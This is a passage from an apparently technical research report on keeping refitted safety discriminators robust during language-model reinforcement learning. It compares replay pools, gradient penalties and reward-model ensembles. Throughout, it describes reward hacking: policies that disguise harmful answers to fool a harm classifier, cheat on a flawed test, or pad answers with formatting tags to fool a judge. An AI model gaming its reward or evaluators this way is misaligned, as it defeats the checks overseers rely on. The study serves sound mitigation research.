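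The rewards may also help explain why the Jev results were milder than those with the programming loophole. On a harmful prompt, a plain refusal earned almost the full reward, much as a rewarded honest report did, so disguising a harmful answer brought no extra reward. Under the probability reward, a disguised harmful answer earned slightly less than a refusal, and passed harm declined. Passed harm increased under the thresholded reward, where both earned the same. If a developer also rewarded helpfulness on harmful prompts, a disguised harmful answer could earn more than a refusal, and the incentives would be closer to those in the programming task.

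## Does mixing old samples into the refit help?

Mixing in old samples improved results in the experiments that compared training with and without them. The gains ranged from a point or two to the difference between success and failure. None of these experiments involved a safety signal. The method is meant to counter forgetting. If a discriminator stops detecting faults that the policy no longer produces, the developer can store examples of those faults and keep training on them.

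### The algorithm

Replay mixing needs a pool of earlier policy outputs and a mixing weight $\rho$, the share of each discriminator batch that comes from the pool. In the distillation experiments of Ma and colleagues, each training step goes as follows:

1. Sample fresh responses from the current policy and pair each one with the teacher's response to the same prompt.
2. Fill a share $\rho$ of the discriminator's batch with comparisons from the pool, and the rest with fresh ones.
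3. Update the discriminator on this batch.
4. Score only the fresh responses, and update the policy on them with GRPO.
5. Add the fresh comparisons to the pool and delete the oldest ones once it is full.

Old comparisons replace fresh ones, so the batch doesn't grow. They affect the policy only through the discriminator's scores. The pool stores the prompt, the teacher's response and the policy's response, because the Bradley-Terry loss needs all three.

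The method works with old data because the labels stay correct. At step 500, a response from step 50 is still one that the policy wrote, and a harmful response is still harmful.

### From eye images to language models

Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues introduced the half-and-half batch in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016). They trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look like photographs, then used the pictures to train a model to estimate where a person is looking. To stop old artefacts from returning, they took half of the generated pictures in each batch from a buffer of earlier ones, and replaced a random part of the buffer with new pictures after each step. The gaze estimates were off by 7.8 degrees on average with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it. Training on unaltered computer-generated pictures gave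 an error of 11.2 degrees, so adversarial training without the buffer made the estimates worse.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* brought replay to imitation learning for a different reason, to reduce the many trials that simulated robots need. Earlier methods discarded each trial after one update. Reusing trials cut the number of interactions by a factor of about 10 on average. But the policy also learned from the old data, so this reduction is weak evidence of how replay affects the discriminator alone.

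Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used replay when training language models to learn reasoning from experts' answers. Their discriminator, called a critic, compares an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. It trains on both new pairs and pairs from a buffer of all earlier ones. On mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3% accuracy with the buffer and 35.4% without it. Plain imitation of the experts' answers reached 35.7%, so adversarial training had no benefit over imitation without the buffer. However, the critic and the policy share one set of weights, so training the critic on old answers also changes the policy directly.

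### How old samples change the reward

In the earlier example with response types A and B, taking half of the negatives from older responses cuts the ideal reward gap from 2.77 to 2.01. A still scores higher than B, but the reward changes less when the policy's latest outputs shift, and that shift may be temporary.

With three types, mixing can also change the order. For the policy that switches from invented answers to unhelpful refusals, suppose the shares are as follows:

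| Type of response | Teacher | Current policy | Older responses | Score, fresh negatives only | Score, half old negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Invented answer | 5% | 1% | 49% | 1.61 | −1.61 |
| Unhelpful refusal | 5% | 49% | 1% | −2.28 | −1.61 |

When the discriminator is refit on fresh negatives only, invented answers score highest, because the policy now gives them less often than the teacher does. The policy is then rewarded for going back to them, which can restart the cycle. When half the negatives are old, both faults score well below a correct answer.

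Ma and colleagues express the same idea as a bound. The discriminator's loss on the mixed batch is a weighted average of its losses on fresh and historical comparisons, and neither loss can be negative. Therefore

$$\mathcal{L}^{\rho} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{fresh}} + \rho\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{hist}} \;\ge\; \rho\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{hist}}$$

If $\rho = 0.5$ and the mixed loss is 0.1, the historical loss is at most 0.2. Each comparison in which the policy's response outscores the teacher's has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so at most 29% of the old comparisons can be in the wrong order. But this bounds only the average loss over the old comparisons. If responses with a particular fault make up 1% of the pool, the discriminator can score them 2 logits above the teacher's answers and add only about 0.02 to the historical loss.

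Their other argument concerns noise. Let $V$ be the variance of the learned reward across repeated training runs, and let $b$ be the bias that old samples introduce, both measured against the ideal reward for the current policy. The mean squared errors are

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{fresh}} = V_{\text{fresh}}, \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{pool}} = V_{\text{pool}} + b^2$$

so pooling helps if it lowers the variance by more than $b^2$. If the variance falls from 1.0 to 0.6, a squared bias of 0.1 leaves pooling ahead, at 0.7 against 1.0. A squared bias of 0.5 leaves it behind, at 1.1.

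The condition assumes, rather than shows, that training on fresh samples alone gives the right reward on average, which an overfitted discriminator would not do. It also assumes that pooling reduces the variance, which isn't guaranteed because the batch stays the same size. Finally, it counts any departure from the current policy's ideal reward as an error. In the table, that ideal reward favours invented answers, and replay is useful because it departs from that reward.

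### The persistent-negatives experiment

Ma and colleagues tested the method, which they call persistent negatives, on two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPT-5 Chat as the teacher. After one pass of ordinary imitation, each student trained against its discriminator for two passes. The control runs used only fresh negatives, while the persistent-negatives runs took half of each batch of 256 comparisons from a pool of 4,096. Each student had three pairs of runs, each pair with a different random seed. The two runs in a pair shared a starting point and data order, and used the same number of discriminator examples and updates.

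Three language models that had played no part in training judged the results on four sets of prompts. A judge gave marks from 1 to 10 to the student's answer and to a reference answer, and the score is the student's percentage of the total, so 50 means parity. Averaged over the four sets, the scores were:

| Student | Judge | Original model | Fresh negatives only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
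| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added 1.0 to 2.0 points, which is small on this scale, but so are the gains from the rest of the training. For the Qwen student, the pool added about 1.5 points averaged over the judges, as much as training without it had gained over the original model. For Llama, it added 1.4 points to a gain of 3.2.

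All 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set favoured the pool. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, this is weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be, because the comparisons share prompts, reference answers and marking instructions. The judges also scored the same student responses, so a lucky training run would raise the scores from all three. With three seeds per student, the size of the effect is uncertain. The marks also measure general answer quality rather than whether a policy has stopped exploiting a harm classifier.

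The discriminator was also tested before each update on how often it picked out the teacher's response over the policy's newest ones. Over the 748 adversarial steps of one run, its accuracy fell below 50% six times with fresh negatives and once with the pool. Such a dip means the policy's latest change had fooled the discriminator more often than not. With the pool, the lowest accuracy rose from 41.4% to 46.1%, while the average barely changed (89.4% to 90.3%).

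Fewer dips could mean that the discriminator forgot less or that the policy changed less abruptly, since each discriminator scored its own policy's responses. To compare the discriminators directly, Ma and colleagues had the final one from each method score the same responses, eight to each of 128 prompts. The rank correlation between their scores for a prompt's eight responses averaged 0.80, so the two discriminators would have given the policy somewhat different updates. But two discriminators trained by the same method from different seeds would also disagree to some extent. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the pool.

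### Which old samples to keep

The methods differ in how far back their buffers reach, and only some of them have been compared with a version that has no buffer:

| Method | Old samples kept | Result without the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Fixed number, overwritten at random | Gaze error 12.2 degrees instead of 7.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | All earlier answers | Accuracy 35.4% instead of 41.3% |
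| Ma and colleagues | The last 16 steps | 1.0 to 2.0 points lower |
| Damani and colleagues | Recent queue plus a sample of the whole run | No comparison |
| Fanconi and colleagues | The last 50 batches, good and bad examples separately | No comparison |

A queue of recent samples keeps the pool close to the current policy, but it soon drops older samples. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the queue covers 16 steps, about 2% of the run, so if the policy returned to an old fault after 20 steps, the pool would no longer contain the earlier examples of it. A queue also doesn't give rare faults extra weight. If 256 new comparisons arrive per step and the batch also holds 256, each comparison enters a batch once on average with or without the pool, which only spreads these uses over a longer time.

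A reservoir holds a random sample of everything seen so far, with every output equally likely to be in it. Old outputs always have some chance of being in the sample, but that chance shrinks as new ones arrive. Suppose a fault appears in 50 comparisons at step 10 and then disappears. By step 748, a reservoir of 4,096 would contain about one of the 50. If each batch drew 128 comparisons from the reservoir, that one would appear about once every 30 steps.

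In VARL, Damani and colleagues took half of the policy outputs in each discriminator batch from a queue and half from a reservoir. Both contained only outputs that had passed the task's automatic check.

The reservoir may help explain why cheating in the flawed-test task stayed near 1% instead of returning to the 10% found in the demonstrations. Cheating outputs passed the faulty test, so they entered the reservoir. If they made up more than about a fifth of it, the negatives as a whole still contained a higher proportion of cheating than the demonstrations, and the discriminator would have continued to penalise cheating. This is untested, because every run used the reservoir.

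Fanconi and colleagues kept separate buffers for good and bad reasoning and drew equally from both. When they labeled reasoning by its answer, the policy's own good solutions went into the "good" buffer. A safety version of this method would store old safe responses as well as harmful ones. If it stored only the harmful ones, the discriminator could learn to treat anything typical of the old policy as a sign of harm.

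A pool can also favour the comparisons that the discriminator got most wrong when they arrived, a variant that Ma and colleagues explored. This is attractive for safety because the discriminator has already missed those faults once. But it would also favour mislabelled examples, which produce high losses even when the discriminator is right.

### The stale-sample objection

A discriminator trained on a pool that includes old samples compares the reference data with a mixture of past policies rather than with the current policy, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* itself points out. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) object in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* that such training doesn't guarantee successful imitation, especially when the pooled samples are far from those of the current policy.

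In the two-type example, suppose the policy has come to match the teacher exactly and gives A 80% of the time, but the older responses contain only 20% A. Negatives drawn half from the current policy and half from the older responses then contain 50% A, and A outscores B by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The difference should be zero, so the reward pushes an already correct policy towards too much A. The error fades as the matched policy's outputs fill the pool of older responses, which happens quickly with a short queue and slowly with a record of the whole run.

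The standard correction is to weight each old sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the pool. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* omits these weights because they are hard to estimate and can make updates very noisy, and it reports that training works well without them. A language model's probabilities can be computed, but the per-token ratios multiply, so a 1% difference per token becomes a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens. The weights would also defeat the purpose of replay here, because an old fault that the policy now rarely produces would get a weight near zero.

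*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical defence of uncorrected replay. If training runs for $K$ rounds and the number of recent policies whose samples are reused grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$, the convergence guarantee still holds, and the benefit of the extra data outweighs the error from stale samples. For 748 rounds, $\sqrt K$ is about 27, so a queue of 16 steps is plausibly short enough, though a condition on growth rates can't be used to verify any particular buffer size. The result doesn't cover a buffer that keeps samples from the whole run.

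Chang and colleagues change what the method is meant to match by treating all the policies so far as one weighted ensemble. Each new policy gets weight $\alpha$, and the weights of the older ones are multiplied by $1-\alpha$. The buffer uses the same weights, so the discriminator correctly measures the ensemble. This did better than *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* on five simulated control tasks. However, the final product is the whole ensemble, so using this method for a chat model would mean picking one of several saved versions at random for each conversation.

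The objection is weaker for safety than for imitation. A developer who wants less harm than the reference data contain has no reason to want a discriminator that stops penalising harm once the policy matches those data. With harm labels, old samples can also counteract the falling share of unsafe outputs. In the earlier example, one response's probability of harm fell from 83% to 17% when the unsafe share fell from 20% to 1%. If half of the batch comes from the earlier period, the unsafe share is 10.5% and the probability is 70%, still above a 50% threshold. This estimate is too high for the current policy, but a penalty that overestimates harm is safer than one that underestimates it.

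Replay slows the response to new faults. When half of a batch of 256 is old samples, a new fault that appears in 1% of outputs supplies about 1.3 examples per batch instead of 2.6. Part of the benefit that Wolf and colleagues found in pooling labels may have come from having more data rather than from the age of the labels.

### Unsampled faults and wrong labels

The pool contains only responses that some policy has already produced, so replay gives the discriminator no examples of harmful responses that have never been sampled. Developers can widen the pool with outputs from other training runs, as Wong and colleagues did for one of their probes, or with examples from people who search for failures.

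Replay repeats wrong labels as well as right ones, so if a judge marks a disguised harmful response as safe, the discriminator is trained on that mistake repeatedly. Better labels can matter far more than keeping more old samples. Fanconi and colleagues got a large gain from answer-based labels in a recipe that already included replay. Storing old responses does make labeling mistakes easier to fix, because a developer with a better judge can relabel the responses. For a probe, this requires storing the text and recomputing the activations, since activations from an earlier model may no longer resemble the current model's.

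With replay, the earlier advice to rescore known faults after every refit also needs to change. If the discriminator trains on the stored examples, it may score them low because it has memorised them, so the developer has to keep some examples of each fault out of the pool for rescoring.

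## Do gradient penalties help?

Gradient penalties have made image GANs more stable, and in one set of simulated robot experiments the policy learned almost nothing without them. But nobody appears to have published a test of one on a safety classifier that developers refit while a language model trains. A gradient penalty is an extra term in the discriminator's loss that discourages large changes in its score for small changes in the input. Unlike replay, which changes the discriminator's training data, it restricts the functions the discriminator can learn.

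### The Lipschitz condition and two penalties

Write $v$ for the discriminator's input as a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. The score $D$ is Lipschitz with constant $k$ if, for any two inputs,

$$|D(v_1) - D(v_2)| \;\le\; k\,\|v_1 - v_2\|$$

With $k = 2$, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 can change the score by at most 0.2. For a differentiable score, this means the size of the gradient, $\|\nabla D(v)\|$, is at most $k$ everywhere.

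The best-known penalty comes from Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator estimates how far, on average, one would have to move the generated data to turn them into the real data. The estimate is valid only if the score is Lipschitz with constant 1. An earlier method limited the slope by clipping the discriminator's weights to a small range, but the discriminators then learned functions that were too simple. Gulrajani and colleagues instead added the term

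$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat v)\| - 1)^2\big], \qquad \hat v = \epsilon\, v_{\text{real}} + (1-\epsilon)\, v_{\text{gen}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so that $\hat v$ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated sample. They used $\lambda = 10$ throughout. The target is a slope of 1, not merely a slope below 1, because the ideal discriminator for this distance has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines that connect matched real and generated points. Penalising only slopes above 1 gave similar results.

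"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" compared a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty to an ordinary GAN on 200 randomly chosen network designs for small images. By a middling standard of image quality, 189 designs succeeded with the Wasserstein GAN and 42 with the ordinary GAN. The two methods also used different losses, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

The other main type of penalty pulls the slope towards 0. Mescheder and colleagues, whose Dirac-GAN illustrated cycling, proposed two simple versions:

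$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\|\nabla D(v)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\|\nabla D(v)\|^2\big]$$

$R_1$ applies the gradient penalty at samples from the reference data $p$, and $R_2$ applies it at samples from the policy's outputs $q$, so neither requires interpolating between the two.

### What a limited slope changes

Limiting the discriminator's slope to $k$ restricts how fast its score can rise just outside the data. If $k = 1$ and a policy output has a logit of −4, no input within a distance of 0.5 can score above −3.5. Without the limit, the discriminator could give a nearby input +4, and the policy could find it. The protection weakens with distance, because an input 10 units away could still score +6. In practice, the limit is also only approximate, because training applies the gradient penalty only at sampled points.

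Group-relative advantages can cancel the benefit of a gradient penalty. If the penalty halves every slope, the differences between the scores in a group also halve, and dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the original advantages. The penalty helps only if it flattens mistaken peaks in the score more than it flattens real differences in quality.

Limiting the discriminator's slope also keeps its signal informative when the two classes are easy to separate. In that case, a perfect image discriminator is flat around every sample. Suppose every real example is at one point and every generated example is at another, a distance $d$ away. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for any $d$ above 0, but the Wasserstein distance is $d$, so it shrinks as the generator moves its examples closer to the real ones.

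A chat model learns from differences between scores, not from the slope. For such a model, a penalty can stop logits from growing without limit on separable data, as they did in the earlier example of two bell curves. But the size of the logits then depends partly on $\gamma$, so the score is no longer the true log density ratio. If $\gamma$ is too high, the scores become nearly equal, which implies slow learning under Razin and colleagues' result on low reward variance.

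### Damping the cycle

The strongest theoretical argument for a zero-centred penalty is that it stops the Dirac-GAN from cycling. In that example, $\theta$ stood for the excess length of the policy's answers and $\psi$ for how much the discriminator rewards length. Without the penalty, nothing pushed $\psi$ back towards 0 when the policy reached the right length.

The discriminator's score is $\psi y$, so its slope is $\psi$ everywhere and both $R_1$ and $R_2$ equal $\gamma\psi^2/2$. This adds the term $-\gamma\psi$ to the discriminator's update. Near the equilibrium, the equations become

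$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{\psi}{2}, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\frac{\theta}{2} - \gamma\psi$$

and their eigenvalues are

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}$$

The real part is negative for any positive $\gamma$, so the pair converges if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps:

| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles indefinitely |
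| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Spirals in, with the distance falling to about 28% on each turn |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | Settles without oscillating |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | Doesn't oscillate, but settles half as fast as at $\gamma = 0.2$ |

A stronger penalty is therefore not always better. At $\gamma = 5$, the discriminator stays so flat that it hardly corrects the policy.

A penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 doesn't have the same effect. The Dirac-GAN's equilibrium requires a slope of 0, and Mescheder and colleagues found that training with this penalty did not converge.

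They also proved that $R_1$ and $R_2$ make more general GANs converge if training starts near an equilibrium and the generator can match the data exactly. When they trained on images without a penalty, the generator soon produced only a few kinds of output. With $R_1$, training was stable on all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection and on 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images of faces.

Whether the damping carries over to a chat model depends on the policy algorithm. In the Dirac-GAN, the policy's updates shrink as the discriminator flattens. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the updates stay full-sized even as the differences between rewards shrink, so the policy can keep oscillating around the equilibrium. Anyone testing a penalty with GRPO should therefore also test it without the division.

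### The disagreement in imitation learning

Two older studies of simulated robots reached different conclusions about whether the penalty is necessary. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) gave the learner at most ten expert demonstrations, each cut from about 1,000 steps to 50. "Off-policy" means that training reuses samples from earlier versions of the policy. Each experiment ran for 12 or 48 hours on 16 parallel workers, with five random seeds.

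Adding a gradient penalty raised the policy from almost no reward to near-expert performance, with a large improvement on every task except the easiest. Without the penalty, spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the discriminator can stretch its input, helped slightly. Adding random noise to the expert labels helped much more than spectral normalisation, but the policy still fell far short of the expert.

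When the policy learned only from fresh samples, however, it reached top performance without the penalty on all five tasks tested. The penalty sped up learning on three of them, including the hardest, a simulated humanoid, and slowed it on the other two.

Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to the value network, which predicts future reward and learns partly from its own predictions for the next step. A false peak in the discriminator's score can spread through these predictions and mislead the policy. GRPO has no value network and normally scores newly generated responses, so training a chat model with it is closer to the case where the penalty was optional.

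In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) searched far more widely, training over 500,000 policies on 10 tasks and varying more than 50 design choices, including seven ways of regularising the discriminator. They then compared the regularisers under the best settings they had found, with 30 random seeds. On the four easiest tasks, all of which Blondé and colleagues had also used, the regularisers made little or no difference, and the policy did very well without any.

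This result depended on a very low learning rate for the discriminator. The best value without a regulariser was 0.000001, about 100 to 300 times lower than the best learning rate for the policy. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the low rate itself acts as a regulariser. They criticise the earlier study for drawing its conclusion from a single configuration, since a discriminator that learns too fast could make the penalty look necessary.

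Regularisation mattered on the harder tasks, such as the humanoid and a robotic hand, and it mattered more when the demonstrations came from people instead of a trained program. Spectral normalisation was best overall. Gradient penalties were slightly worse, level with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and weight decay, which keeps its weights small. For gradient penalties, a target slope of 1 was slightly better than 0 on most tasks, but 0 was much better when the robotic hand learned to hammer a nail from human demonstrations.

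Blondé and colleagues later replied that dropout and weight decay also keep a network from becoming too steep, though less directly. On that reading, both studies imply that difficult tasks require some restraint on the discriminator, and a gradient penalty is one of several options. Orsini and colleagues' conclusion is more reliable for these tasks because their search was wider. Neither study used text or measured harm.

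Slope limits remain common in this field. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a gradient penalty by default in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation seemed to improve stability, but did not test this rigorously.

### The problem of distance between texts

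A token can't be changed slightly, as an image can. A gradient penalty for text therefore has to act on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, or on the hidden states computed from them. Its usefulness depends on whether responses with similar embeddings or hidden states are also similarly harmful.

A gradient penalty limits how much a discriminator's score can change between nearby representations, but inputs with nearby representations may not be equally safe. "Never mix bleach and ammonia" and "Always mix bleach and ammonia" differ by one word. Suppose their representations are 0.1 apart and the correct logits are +3 and −3. A correct discriminator then needs a slope of at least 60 somewhere between them, while a Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow their scores to differ by only 0.1. A strong penalty would therefore make the discriminator worse at telling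 them apart. The same dangerous instructions in English and Finnish may also have representations that are far apart, in which case limiting the slope does little to make their scores agree.

The penalty towards 1 is also harder to apply to text, because a point halfway between two embeddings usually corresponds to no token. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a small text GAN on 32-character sequences, but its generator passed its probabilities for each character directly to the discriminator without choosing a character, so in-between points were valid inputs. The samples contained many spelling mistakes, and Gulrajani and colleagues left open whether the approach would work beyond a toy model. A chat model's responses consist of actual tokens, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ fit more naturally.

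A gradient penalty on hidden states can also fail because the discriminator's earlier layers can learn to move the representations of similar texts further apart. A small change in the text can then still change the score sharply, even if the slope in the hidden space is gentle. Freezing those layers prevents this.

For a linear probe $D(h) = w\cdot h + b$ on a frozen copy of the model, the gradient with respect to $h$ is $w$ at every input. The zero-centred penalties $R_1$ and $R_2$ therefore both reduce to $\gamma\|w\|^2/2$, which is ordinary weight decay. A developer who already trains the probe with weight decay would gain nothing from adding either penalty.

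### Related tests on language models

Published work on refitted language-model discriminators has mostly used methods other than gradient penalties. Damani and colleagues use a feature map to choose what the discriminator sees, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compares different warm-ups, losses and discriminator sizes. Two methods from 2026 sound like gradient penalties but smooth something else.

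*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model that gives a score $r_t$ after every token, and penalises differences between neighbouring scores:

$$\sum_t (r_{t+1} - r_t)^2$$

Most tokens add little to the quality of a response, so the score should usually stay steady. In the ideal case, each score is the expected final reward given the text so far. The penalty reduced noise in the token scores, but it limits only how much the score changes within one response, not how much it differs between two similar responses. A disguised harmful answer could keep a high score throughout and incur almost no penalty.

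Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model alone and regularise the policy. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, they maximise

$$J(\theta) - c\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $c$ sets the strength. This favours policies whose reward would change little if their parameters changed slightly. The argument for it runs as follows:

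1. A policy at such a flat maximum rarely produces pairs of similar responses with very different rewards.
2. If true quality changes smoothly between similar responses, any such pair is evidence of an error in the reward model.
3. A flat maximum therefore avoids the reward model's false peaks.

The proof assumes continuous actions and a meaningful distance between them, so it doesn't strictly cover text. But in an experiment where a larger reward model supplied the gold labels, the training reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses as the policy's gradient shrank.

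The method estimates the extra term by computing the gradient twice, the second time after a small change to the parameters. This raised the time for one policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a KL penalty on Qwen 2.5 models:

| Task and model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
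|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| General instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| General instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with a model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The first three rows show how often a model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. That model had also supplied the labels for the reward model, so the policy may have exploited errors that the two models shared. The mathematics results are more convincing because an answer key provided the gold score. Without regularisation, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and formatting tags, and its gradient grew as it began to do so. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from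 37.5% before training to 1.9%.

These are good results against a fixed reward, and they suggest tracking the size of the policy's gradient as a warning sign. But Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may have flat maxima where its scores are wrong. In that case the method could encourage exploitation, and the gradient's size would not reveal it. They didn't observe this, but it is easy to imagine in safety training. If a policy disguises all its harmful answers and a classifier scores every one 0.95, the rewards don't vary and the gradient is zero, as it would be for a policy that always answered safely.

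### A smooth score for the wrong feature

A discriminator can satisfy any of these penalties and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a score that rises by 0.01 logits per token has a very small slope, but a policy can still gain 10 logits by adding 1,000 tokens.

A gradient penalty does not prevent overfitting either. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained on only 1,000 images of digits, the gap between the discriminator's losses on training and held-out images grew with the penalty, as it did with weight clipping.

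A gradient penalty can even push a discriminator towards shortcuts. Suppose safe and harmful training examples differ by 4 units in length and by 0.5 units in a feature that reflects harm, and that either feature separates the classes perfectly. A linear discriminator needs a slope of 1 on length alone, or 8 on the harm feature alone, to put the classes 4 logits apart. A zero-centred penalty is proportional to the square of the slope, so it is 64 times as large if the discriminator uses the harm feature. The combination with the smallest penalty gets about 98% of the difference from length. If the policy then writes a harmful answer of the usual safe length, the harm feature lowers its score by only 0.06 logits.

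## Do ensembles of discriminators help?

Ensembles, which combine the scores of several discriminators into one reward, usually reduce exploitation but don't end it, because their members tend to share errors. If the errors were unrelated, a response would have to fool most of the members to earn a high score. Most of the evidence comes from fixed reward models for helpfulness or summarisation, not from refitted safety discriminators.

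### Ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For $k$ members with scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, they are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i \big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The last rule subtracts a multiple of the variance between members, so disagreement lowers the reward. With five members and $\lambda = 0.5$, the rules might score four responses to a suspicious-looking prompt as follows:

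| Response | Members' logits | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Unusual but safe answer | 4, 4, 3, 3, −1 | 2.6 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Harmful, fools three members | 6, 6, 6, −2, −2 | 2.8 | −2 | −4.9 |
| Harmful, fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the harmful answer that fools three members above both safe responses. The two cautious rules correct this, but they also rank the unusual safe answer below a refusal. All three rules give the top score to the harmful answer that fools every member.

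The cautious rules also need scores on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry loss lets each member add its own constant to every score for a prompt. If one member's constant is −10, the minimum will almost always be that member's score, so the other four will rarely affect the result. The mean doesn't have this problem under GRPO, because the constants cancel within a group. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) sets the constants by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

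A fourth method averages the members' weights instead of their scores, which produces a single model.

### The errors that averaging leaves

Suppose each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho \ge 0$. One can then split each error into a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and a private part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging divides the variance of the private part by $k$ and leaves the shared part as it was:

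$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

Averaging five discriminators leaves 20% of the variance of a single one if their errors are independent, but 60% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.5$. At that correlation, adding more members cannot reduce the variance below 50%.

Optimisation then favours responses that benefit from the shared errors. In the earlier best-of-100 example, quality and error each averaged 1.77 in the selected response. If half of the error variance is shared, an ensemble of five raises the selected response's quality to 1.98 and lowers its error to 1.19. But the shared part of that error rises from 0.89 to 0.99, because shared error now makes up more of the variation in the score.

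Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' scores alone, and so their disagreement, can never identify the error that all members share. If every member overrates a response by 2, the scores are the same as if the response were better by 2 and every member were right. A developer therefore needs an outside measure such as a gold score. But the gold score is subtracted from every member's score, so random noise in it looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that a second gold score with independent errors removes this distortion.

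Real judges can make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

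Majority voting was also little or no better than the best single model. It scored 72.0% against 71.8% on this dataset and was 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on two others. More elaborate voting schemes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct answers. The task has little to do with harm, and nobody was optimising against the judges, but the result is a reason not to treat models from different companies as independent.

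### Experiments with fixed reward models

Coste and colleagues used a set-up similar to that of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the labels and the gold score. They trained five small reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the order of the data and the random initialization of the output layer. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between human annotators.

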